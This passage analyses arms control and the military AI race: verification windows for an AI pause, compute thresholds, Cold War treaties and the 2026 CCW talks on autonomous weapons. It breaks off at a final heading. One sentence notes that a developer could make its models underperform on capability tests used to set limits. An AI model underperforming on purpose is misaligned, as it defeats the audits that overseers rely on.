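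The window for answering a violation of such a ban would also start at days rather than a year. In Gan's closest case, two countries have equal AI, so any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. No amount of monitoring can deter this if a slight lead is decisive, but for drones it usually isn't. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drone innovations within months, and neither has won the war through them. The victim of a violation could also respond quickly by updating its own permitted drones.

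The larger difference is how much the two sides would gain from a limit. In Gan's example, a lower risk of catastrophe accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 that each government gains from a pause. Ordinary attack drones carry no comparable shared danger. If the risk of catastrophe is zero and everything else stays the same, the gain falls to 0.6 and the critical window rises from 6.89 months to about 54. Control of a drone fleet is also worth less than control of the most advanced AI, which reduces the temptation to cheat, but even with that value cut in half, the critical window is about 23 months. These figures are not estimates for a real treaty, but they suggest that states would pay for much less monitoring of drones than of frontier AI, and would need either a long warning or very cheap inspections.

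### Terms that keep up with the technology

A short pause needs less monitoring. If the pause ends before a cheater could catch up, the leader restarts while still ahead, even if it never notices the cheating. By Gan's figures, a first term could last just under 12 months and, if the parties renewed it, a second could last about eight and a half months. A third would have to be shorter than seven months.

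But this protection disappears if the leader renews the pause without knowing that the follower has already begun to cheat. Review dates therefore work only if inspectors can confirm past compliance before each renewal. They also require diplomats to move quickly enough to revise rules every few months, and the CCW's expert group has yet to agree on a first set after working since 2017.

A treaty could instead set a schedule in advance for shortening the deadline to detect violations, to less than 8.6 months by the end of the first year of Gan's pause and less than 5.7 by the end of the second. A fixed one-year deadline would be short enough on the first day, but if the follower cheated at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline even though the follower had already caught up. With a schedule, governments would know what monitoring they had to build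 before the old methods became too slow.

Limits on training compute also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act sets a fixed compute threshold, although the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. The Act allows updates but has no formula for them. One proposal would raise the threshold, which makes sense for a regulator that wants to avoid supervising a growing number of ordinary models. But a treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower its limit as algorithms improved.

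States would have trouble agreeing on even the initial threshold for banning training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four give a threshold, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building controls into chips, expects states to renegotiate thresholds continuously, because a country that makes its own chips could leave the controls out.

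An automatic formula would avoid some of these negotiations, and no single party could block an update. But nobody can predict algorithmic progress well enough to write the formula years ahead. AI Futures Project suggests adjusting limits to the measured capabilities of AI models instead. That would follow the technology more closely, but a developer could make its models underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this, though its proposal mainly concerns American companies, whose auditors would have government backing.

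Another option is to slow the growth in compute that shortens the window in Gan's model. Baker and colleagues think that nobody can prevent violations indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve, but that rules on chip manufacturing could keep verification useful for longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new chips, which looks feasible because so few factories can make them. Persuading governments and companies to accept the lost revenue would be much harder. AI Futures Project warns that if they kept adding chips during a pause, the unused compute could cause a very fast burst of progress once the agreement collapsed.

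In Gan's example, each month that the leader needs to restart shortens the period of possible cooperation by about four months. Two governments might reduce this loss by agreeing in advance on what evidence would count, who would judge it and how soon a pause would end. But they would then respond just as quickly to a false alarm. Gan assumes that every reported violation is real, but tools such as Kimpson's power sensor can raise false alarms. A safer procedure might first require the host to give immediate access to the suspected data center and switch off its chips. The other side could restart its own program only if the host refused.

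## What earlier arms races did to arms control

Rivals sometimes signed agreements while racing to build battleships, bombers and missiles. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026) counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. To judge how racing affects arms control, it is more useful to compare cases in which the same rivals tried twice, or tried to limit two kinds of weapon, and succeeded only once. A list of failures would prove little, since most rivals never agree on anything.

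Coe and Vaynman used several such cases to test their model, in which inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that they help an attacker.

| Attempt | What the limits would cover | What a rival could see without inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval talks, 1921–1930 | Large warships | Nearly all construction | Limits on size, guns and total tonnage |
| Other talks between the world wars | Aircraft and armies | Too little | No agreement |
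| Freeze proposal, 1964 | Missiles, bombers and missile defenses | Too little | No agreement |
| SALT I, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers | Silos and submarines | Cap on launchers |
| INF talks, 1980–1983 | Mobile medium-range missiles | Too little | No agreement |
| INF talks, 1985–1987 | The same missiles | Too little | Ban with inspections |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Too little | No lasting deal, then war |

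### Battleships but not bombers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships, and Japan was spending roughly a third of its government budget on its navy. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the three countries' battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Neither this treaty nor the London treaty of 1930 provided for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any secret one before long.

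Aircraft and armies were harder to watch. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Inspections could have helped, and Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919 with some success. But Britain itself refused to accept inspectors. An Admiralty memorandum of 1932 warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defenses in the Philippines.

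Britain was therefore hiding weakness rather than a secret weapon. An army whose AI often fails might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

The model explains well why the great powers limited ships and not aircraft, but not why they wanted limits in 1922. The cost of the naval race is a likely reason. *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives another, which is that both sides gained something. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home.

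The treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, although navies put some of the money into cruisers just below the treaties' size limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

### Iraq

Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and it concealed most of its biological program for years afterwards. Inspectors learned about the concealed work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programs, but American intelligence agencies kept reporting that the programs were continuing. Coe and Vaynman note that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption, because the agencies expected Iraq to hide the evidence.

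The security service that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam. Inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could learn how to reach him, and the United States was then helping people who wanted to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took his refusals of such requests as proof that he had weapons.

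Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. The claim about the war is doubtful. Iraq let inspectors back in November 2002, and they entered a presidential palace within weeks, but the United States invaded the following March. Coe and Vaynman could reply that by then only much longer and fuller access would have convinced Washington.

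The Iraq case is good evidence that inspections can threaten a government, but we can learn little from it about arms races, because the United States responded with sanctions, air strikes and finally an invasion rather than by building weapons to match Iraq's.

### From the freeze to SALT I

The freeze proposed in 1964 would have held American and Soviet missiles, bombers and missile defenses at their existing numbers, but the Soviet Union refused inspections. In private, American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either, because the inspectors might learn about warheads and the devices that helped missiles get past defenses.

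Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which required no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said in 1972 that photographic satellites were "the primary means of verification for SALT", according to The Space Review. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside a factory or warehouse, so the negotiators changed what they limited and capped launchers. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. According to Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, every major arms-control agreement since has included this rule.

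The Soviet missile buildup probably also helped make SALT I acceptable to Moscow. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have locked in Soviet inferiority. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up, and SALT I allowed it 1,618 land-based launchers against 1,054 for the United States. Better satellite pictures made SALT I verifiable, but satellites alone can't explain why it succeeded, because the first American spy satellite had returned pictures in August 1960, well before the freeze failed.

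If so, a state that is behind may refuse a limit until it has caught up. A country that thinks it is losing the military AI race would probably not agree to limits, even if someone invents a good method of inspection.

### The two rounds of INF talks

Satellites alone could not verify compliance in either round of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), because the missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time. American officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and the United States eventually concluded that it could not accept such inspections either.

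In the second round, negotiators settled for narrower inspections. These included permanent monitoring at one missile factory in each country, with a sensor at the Soviet factory that could identify the banned missile. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and disorder, which the Americans could see with little harm to the military balance.

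Coe and Vaynman present the pair as a change from a severe trade-off to a mild one. This fits the last months of the negotiations, when arguments over inspections delayed a treaty whose other terms were settled. It is less convincing for 1983, when the two sides disagreed about what to ban. Ronald Reagan wanted the Soviet Union to scrap missiles it had already deployed in return for the United States not deploying its own, and Moscow wanted British and French missiles counted. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles reached Europe. Better inspection procedures would probably not have prevented the walkout.

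### What the 40% figure means

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over the past two centuries. They infer that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

The 40% figure is the share of the world's military spending that went to these races, including spending that no proposed treaty would have touched, such as soldiers' pay. If safer inspections would have allowed deals that saved a tenth of the money spent in these races, the trade-off would be responsible for 4% of the world's military spending. The right fraction might be larger or smaller than a tenth, and the 40% figure does not help to estimate it.

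Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in all three of their settings, which they chose because they differed in period, weapons and type of state. This is a reasonable test of whether the idea applies widely, but it cannot establish how many other negotiations failed because of the trade-off rather than because one side did not want a limit.

### Weapons built to be traded away

A government may build a weapon partly so that it has something to give up in negotiations. Supporters of this bargaining-chip argument often cite missile defense. The Soviet Union rejected Lyndon Johnson's proposal to limit it, then agreed to talks in June 1968, days after the US Senate voted to fund an American system. The talks led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

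*The Purposes of Arms Control* describes a messier bargain. Richard Nixon wanted a dozen sites for a system called Safeguard, but the Senate approved the first phase in 1969 only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected Congress to block the rest, so he supported a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle. Then Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites, and the Defense Department pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site. The final treaty allowed two each.

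Safeguard probably gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. But the United States proposed low limits when the program looked weak at home and higher ones when it looked stronger, which is roughly the opposite of what the bargaining-chip argument predicts.

The INF missiles are a better example. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe and offered at the same time to negotiate. Some of the missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, so Washington traded new weapons for more than twice as many Soviet ones. Both sides gave up working missiles that their militaries valued. But the deployment first caused the talks to collapse, and the treaty came only after a new leader took over in Moscow.

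Bargaining chips that governments never traded receive less attention. In 1973 Henry Kissinger supported long-range cruise missiles partly as something to offer in the next round of talks. The armed services came to value them, and the United States still has them. Reagan refused to give up his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for advanced missile defenses, even when Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in exchange at Reykjavik in 1986. A list of treaties includes only the programs that governments did trade, so it makes the strategy of building weapons as bargaining chips look more successful than it was.

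Exploits against AI would be especially poor bargaining chips, since they have to stay secret. Drones would be better, because a rival can see and count them.

### When rivals have had enough

Rivals may also negotiate because a race has become too expensive or too frightening. In the late 1980s, independent scholars estimated that the Soviet military consumed 15 to 17% of the country's economic output. Gorbachev had strong reasons to spend some of that money elsewhere, much as the naval powers had in 1922.

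Fear can have the same effect. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis made the danger of nuclear war real to leaders who had discussed it in the abstract. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within ten months of the crisis. Nothing comparable has happened recently, and Weisiger doubts that lesser scares would be enough. It isn't obvious that Cold War false alarms made governments more open to arms control.

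An arms race can exhaust only one side. The Soviet economy was in much worse shape than the American one in 1987, so the Soviet Union could have signed the INF Treaty partly because it was losing the race. If so, the treaty is weaker evidence that racing leads to balanced limits.

Weisiger adds that if one government appears eager for an agreement, the other may demand political concessions in return. Each therefore has a reason to seem indifferent, even when it is worried about the race.

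### The missiles with several warheads

Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets, are the clearest Cold War example of an arms race outpacing a possible limit. The United States, which wanted them partly to overwhelm future Soviet defenses, began flight-testing them in August 1968. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union began in November 1969, and in April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge both countries to suspend deployment of such weapons.

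MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on them that suited its own position. The American version would have stopped flight tests, which the Soviet Union had not yet begun, and required inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet version would have banned production and deployment but allowed tests, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. The United States deployed its first MIRVed missiles in June 1970. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and soon deployed them.

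SALT I did not limit warheads. The American Minuteman III missile carried three and the Poseidon submarine missile about ten, so the United States could add thousands of warheads without building another launcher.

A ban on MIRV tests would have been fairly easy to verify before either side had finished testing, because radar could follow missile tests from outside the other country. Once a state had a working MIRV, satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. By the time the talks got going, the race had used up most of the period in which the two sides could have verified a simple ban.

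The United States and the Soviet Union later regained some of the arms control they had lost. SALT II, signed in 1979, treated every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads and provided for inspections. But this took more than 20 years, and by then each country had thousands of extra warheads.

Military AI may not go through a similar period of visible testing. Engineers can train and test targeting software inside a building, and a drone's test flight looks the same whether a person or software picks the target.

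### Bans with and without the main powers

All the major military powers supported the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, although some such weapons had already been built. That year a Chinese company was selling a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army was developing one of its own, which the Pentagon canceled shortly before the talks ended.

The ban on blinding lasers may have been easier to agree on because no full arms race had begun. It also required armies to give up little. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and the dazzlers that blind temporarily, and a rifle is usually more useful than a blinding laser anyway. Governments accepted the protocol without inspections, presumably because secret cheating would bring little advantage. An army would lose much more by giving up autonomous drones.

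When members of the CCW could not agree to ban antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions, other negotiations produced the bans outside it. Canada led the talks that produced a mine treaty in 1997, and Norway led those that produced a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Both treaties require members to report and destroy their stockpiles, but neither allows inspections on demand as the INF Treaty did.

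These treaties led members to destroy tens of millions of mines and had some effect on outsiders. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016. But Russia and Ukraine have used them since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster-munitions convention. All five are near Russia and said that the threat from it had grown. Their decisions are strong evidence that danger can make states less willing to keep limits they have accepted. However, the danger was a Russian invasion, not a competition in building mines. Russia had also never joined either treaty, so the limits these states gave up had never bound its army.

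### What statistics can and cannot show

Few quantitative studies directly measure how arms races affect arms-control agreements. *Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis, examined treaties from 1816 to 1987. It found that military spending tended to fall shortly before treaties that limit weapons and rise before treaties that set humanitarian rules for fighting. Limits on weapons also tended to follow periods with fewer serious disputes. After both kinds of treaty, spending was restrained for about three years and then began growing again.

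This fits the view that rivals sign limits when a race is already slowing. It could also mean that governments cut spending because they expected a treaty. The comparison is between two types of treaty, so it does not show how often racing states reached limits compared with non-racing states.

Even that comparison would be misleading, because governments seek limits mainly where there are weapons to limit. Norway and Denmark don't aim missiles at each other, so their lack of a treaty capping such missiles is not a failure of arms control. The following results are invented for a hypothetical study of 200 pairs of countries.

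| | 100 pairs in a race | 100 pairs not in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that negotiate | 40 | 4 |
| Pairs that reach a limit | 10 | 2 |
| Share of all pairs with a limit | 10% | 2% |
| Share of negotiations that succeed | 25% | 50% |

Races appear to make agreements five times as likely when all pairs are counted, but to halve the chance of success when only negotiations are counted. Neither figure measures the effect of racing, because the four pairs that negotiated without a race are probably unusual and may have had an easy problem to solve. Measuring that effect would require knowing what the racing pairs would have done without a race.

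*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares three ways of slowing an arms race: acting alone, negotiating, and tacit bargaining, in which each side adjusts its behavior to the other's without a formal agreement. The best choice depends on what the rivals want. If each would rather race than accept any mutual limit, which game theorists call deadlock, no method of bargaining will help. Better information can help if both want a limit but fear cheating.

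*Arms Races and Cooperation* also considers several sources of uncertainty. A government may exaggerate or hide its strength, its rival may have poor intelligence or misread what it sees, and leaders may not fully control their own armed forces. Any of these could defeat a quiet attempt at restraint, since a rival might never notice it. The paper draws its examples from races that did not end in war. Rivals that fought may have tried the same strategies and failed, so the examples cannot show how often those strategies work in general.

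*Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) finds, using a formal model, that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war or for peace. In some circumstances, a state can even bring on violence by stopping its arming. The result is about war rather than treaties, but it is a reason not to assume that every halt in an arms race is progress.

Risse (2022), in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, examines what governments say they support. A threatened state loses more by accepting limits on its own weapons, but it also gains more from limits on its rival's. Risse argues that these effects roughly cancel out, except when a weaker state faces a major power, because the major power can shape an agreement in its own favor. To measure support, Risse coded 1,178 UN General Assembly resolutions on arms control. This avoids looking only at successful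 treaties, but voting for a resolution is far easier for a government than giving up a weapon.

### Hostility, new leaders and bad timing

Perhaps arms races have little effect of their own, and hostility both drives states to arm and stops them from agreeing. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) takes this position, arguing that China and Russia want to overturn an international order that the United States wants to preserve, so no treaty can satisfy all three. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official and vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, which includes the belief that American weapons incite rivals to build more in a list of "fallacies" (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

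Trachtenberg's main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that if neither side could defend its cities, the Soviet Union would have less reason to build large offensive forces. The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from then carrying out its biggest buildup of missiles able to destroy American ones. But this does not show that hostility alone was responsible, since SALT I left both sides free to add warheads and the United States had begun doing so first.

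Hostility also cannot explain why the same enemies failed to agree in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. Trachtenberg answers that Moscow signed treaties to gain an advantage and then cheated on them. His argument concerns whether the agreements were good for the United States, not whether hostile states can make them.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Their main example from a tense period is the INF Treaty, and their examples from calmer periods are SALT I and the US–Russian Moscow Treaty of 2002. They also show that known cheating need not end negotiations. The Soviet Union had built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty, but the United States still negotiated the INF Treaty with it before they resolved the dispute.

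These examples don't cover every case, and the INF Treaty is a less clear one than it looks, because the talks collapsed in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and succeeded after relations had begun to improve. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* likewise finds that agreements became relatively easy once the Soviet Union had collapsed and harder as relations with Russia soured. Hostility seems to make agreement harder, though it does not make it impossible.

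Vaynman's book proposes domestic upheaval as another cause. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat, for example, will not bother to negotiate. If a new leader takes over the rival state and the estimate falls to 50%, a deal becomes worth the risk, provided that inspections are strict. When states already cooperate, the same uncertainty encourages them to write down their informal understandings, with only light monitoring. Neither case requires the other side to know that the new leader is friendlier.

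The INF Treaty fits this idea well. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Reagan's political troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal, and in September 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to keep to limits. A doctoral thesis by Vaynman (2014) tested the idea on agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found them more likely after leadership changes and public unrest, after controlling for other causes. But upheaval is not enough by itself. The INF talks collapsed between the deaths of two Soviet leaders, in November 1982 and February 1984.

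Domestic politics can also lead governments to build weapons in order to get an arms-control agreement approved. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that presidents with a reputation for favoring peace lack credibility when they propose cuts and have to make concessions to win the support of well-informed legislators. Before the Senate approved the New START treaty in December 2010, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

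### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it permitted. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western help for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases, but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits.

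Hostility over Ukraine is therefore the most direct explanation for the treaty's decline. Competition in weapons also contributed, partly because of China, which had never signed the treaty. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. Many American politicians came to believe that a treaty with Russia alone constrained the United States while leaving China free to build. China refused to join talks while its arsenal was so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Moscow had objected to the 1964 freeze for much the same reason.

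In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States had not formally accepted when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Neither verification nor procedure had prevented a replacement, since each country's inspectors had counted warheads on the other's missiles for nine years, and the two governments did not need any other country's consent to continue.

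## What the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show

A new protocol on autonomous weapons can be adopted only if none of the 128 parties to the CCW objects. The parties began discussing the subject in 2014, when armies hardly used AI in combat, and were still discussing it in November 2026. The same governments stated their positions repeatedly over those years, so one can check whether the positions changed as the weapons spread.

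### From informal meetings to a draft

The first meetings, from 2014 to 2016, were informal. In December 2016 a review conference created the Group of Governmental Experts, but only to explore options.

In 2017 Russia opposed new rules, arguing in part that there were no working autonomous weapons to regulate. Yet International Business Times reported that year that the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov was developing a weapon whose AI would choose targets and shoot at them. In 2018 the United States argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomy could spare civilians by making strikes more precise. France and Germany suggested a political declaration, which would not have been legally binding.

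China said in April 2018 that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition covered only machines that nobody could stop once started and that could teach themselves to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They affirmed that international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles created no new obligations.

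The review conference of December 2021 was the first real chance to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, New Zealand and many others wanted a total ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The United States had just proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, and Russia also opposed binding rules. The conference agreed only to continue the discussions.

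Russia invaded Ukraine two months later, and agreeing on procedure became much harder. When the expert group met in March 2022, Russia complained of discriminatory barriers to its participation and blocked basic decisions for two days. Switzerland denied having any travel rule that kept Russian officials out. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, the Brazilian chair then made the meeting informal so that states could at least talk. The webcast was switched off at Russia's insistence, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*. The group's report that July contained no prohibitions or regulations, as Stop Killer Robots complained in *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*.

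In November 2023 the parties agreed on a stronger mandate, which told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the mandate because "instrument" could mean either a treaty or guidelines.

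The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a draft and revised it after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The annual meetings of the CCW remained difficult. Russia objected to observers in 2023 and again in 2024, when it would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). The parties had trouble finding anyone willing to preside over the 2026 review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) described this as unsurprising given how earlier meetings had gone. Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, eventually agreed to preside.

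### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but argues that its definition leaves important questions open.

The report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. By that definition, an air-defense battery with an automatic mode probably counts even if its crew never switches the mode on, because it could shoot down a crewed aircraft.

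The chair also distinguished between two ways of giving a weapon its targets. If soldiers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon to attack it, they have chosen the targets, and the weapon seems to fall outside the definition. If they instead send it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the weapon selects the tanks itself and falls within the definition. In practice the two cases may be hard to tell apart, because a formation can scatter before the weapon arrives, and the software then has to determine which vehicles belonged to it.

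Sari's main worry is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would leave out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, which the chair thought meant the same thing, may include any sensor or computer that could contribute to an attack. In a network like the one the United States is planning, the parts that find a target and the parts that strike it may change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list the weapon's components in advance.

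Some governments joined the consensus on the report without accepting much of what it seemed to say. In the United Nations transcript, Turkey says that the word "must" in the report refers only to obligations a state already has, and that the references to human control set no new legal standard. Turkey also repeats that the group's work should not become a step toward a binding instrument. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the American and Russian delegations had already deleted or weakened provisions that most states supported.

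### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but a vote, unlike a meeting in Geneva, shows every government's choice. The figures below are from the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
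| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The resolutions became more demanding while the vote totals stayed roughly stable. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 they agreed to hold consultations in New York, and in 2025 they urged the CCW to finish its draft with a view to future negotiations. On October 29, 2026, they called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. That the stronger text still received 163 votes probably means support is growing.

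The 163 states did not all want the same thing. The resolution mentions an instrument, not a treaty. By Løvold's count, 130 countries have signaled support for a treaty. Reuters reported that about 100 favored binding rules during the November talks, and only about a dozen there supported a one-year deadline. These counts come from different sources and cover different groups of states, but they suggest that the least specific proposals have the widest support.

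### The dispute over who could speak

The seventh review conference, which was due to run from November 16 to 20, 2026, nearly stalled before it began. On November 12 and 13, two annual CCW meetings, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas because Russia wanted to restrict observers.

Russia's real target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment stop if any state complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) notes that the United States and Britain also objected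 to the Russian conditions.

On the Monday, Russia blocked the conference's agenda as well. The parties still discussed autonomous weapons that week, but much of the drafting was done in private. The public account therefore depends heavily on Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Reports by Reuters and the Associated Press agree with his account of the main events.

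### Three timetables

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee dealing with the question, proposed 30 days, split evenly between 2027 and 2028. Both plans set a firm date for a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it.

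The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The path would have lasted until around the next review conference, in 2031.

A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. The text then became weaker at almost every stage, as Løvold describes.

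| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| October 23 | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions |
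| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. For part of Friday night the text also included a "presumption of a protocol", which would have made a binding result the default, but the phrase was gone from the next version.

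At 2:00 Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said quietly that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority gave up both phrases, and the conference ended with a mandate to finish work by 2028.

### How much the final wording matters

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favorably (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Diplomats told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function (*Killer robots*, 2026).

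The word "elaborate" may be less of a defeat than it sounds, because a mandate with that wording has already led to a binding treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced the treaty in 2024. The word "instrument" does not rule out a treaty either. In December 2002 the CCW parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions without settling its legal form, and they adopted it as a binding protocol less than a year later.

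The precedents depend on the main powers eventually wanting, or at least tolerating, a binding text. The 2003 protocol mostly concerns clearing up after a war and takes no important weapon away from anyone. The mandate on autonomous weapons leaves Russia and the United States free to object to the rules, their legal status, or both. It also explicitly requires work "by consensus", which was already the usual practice.

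### Do positions follow weapons programs?

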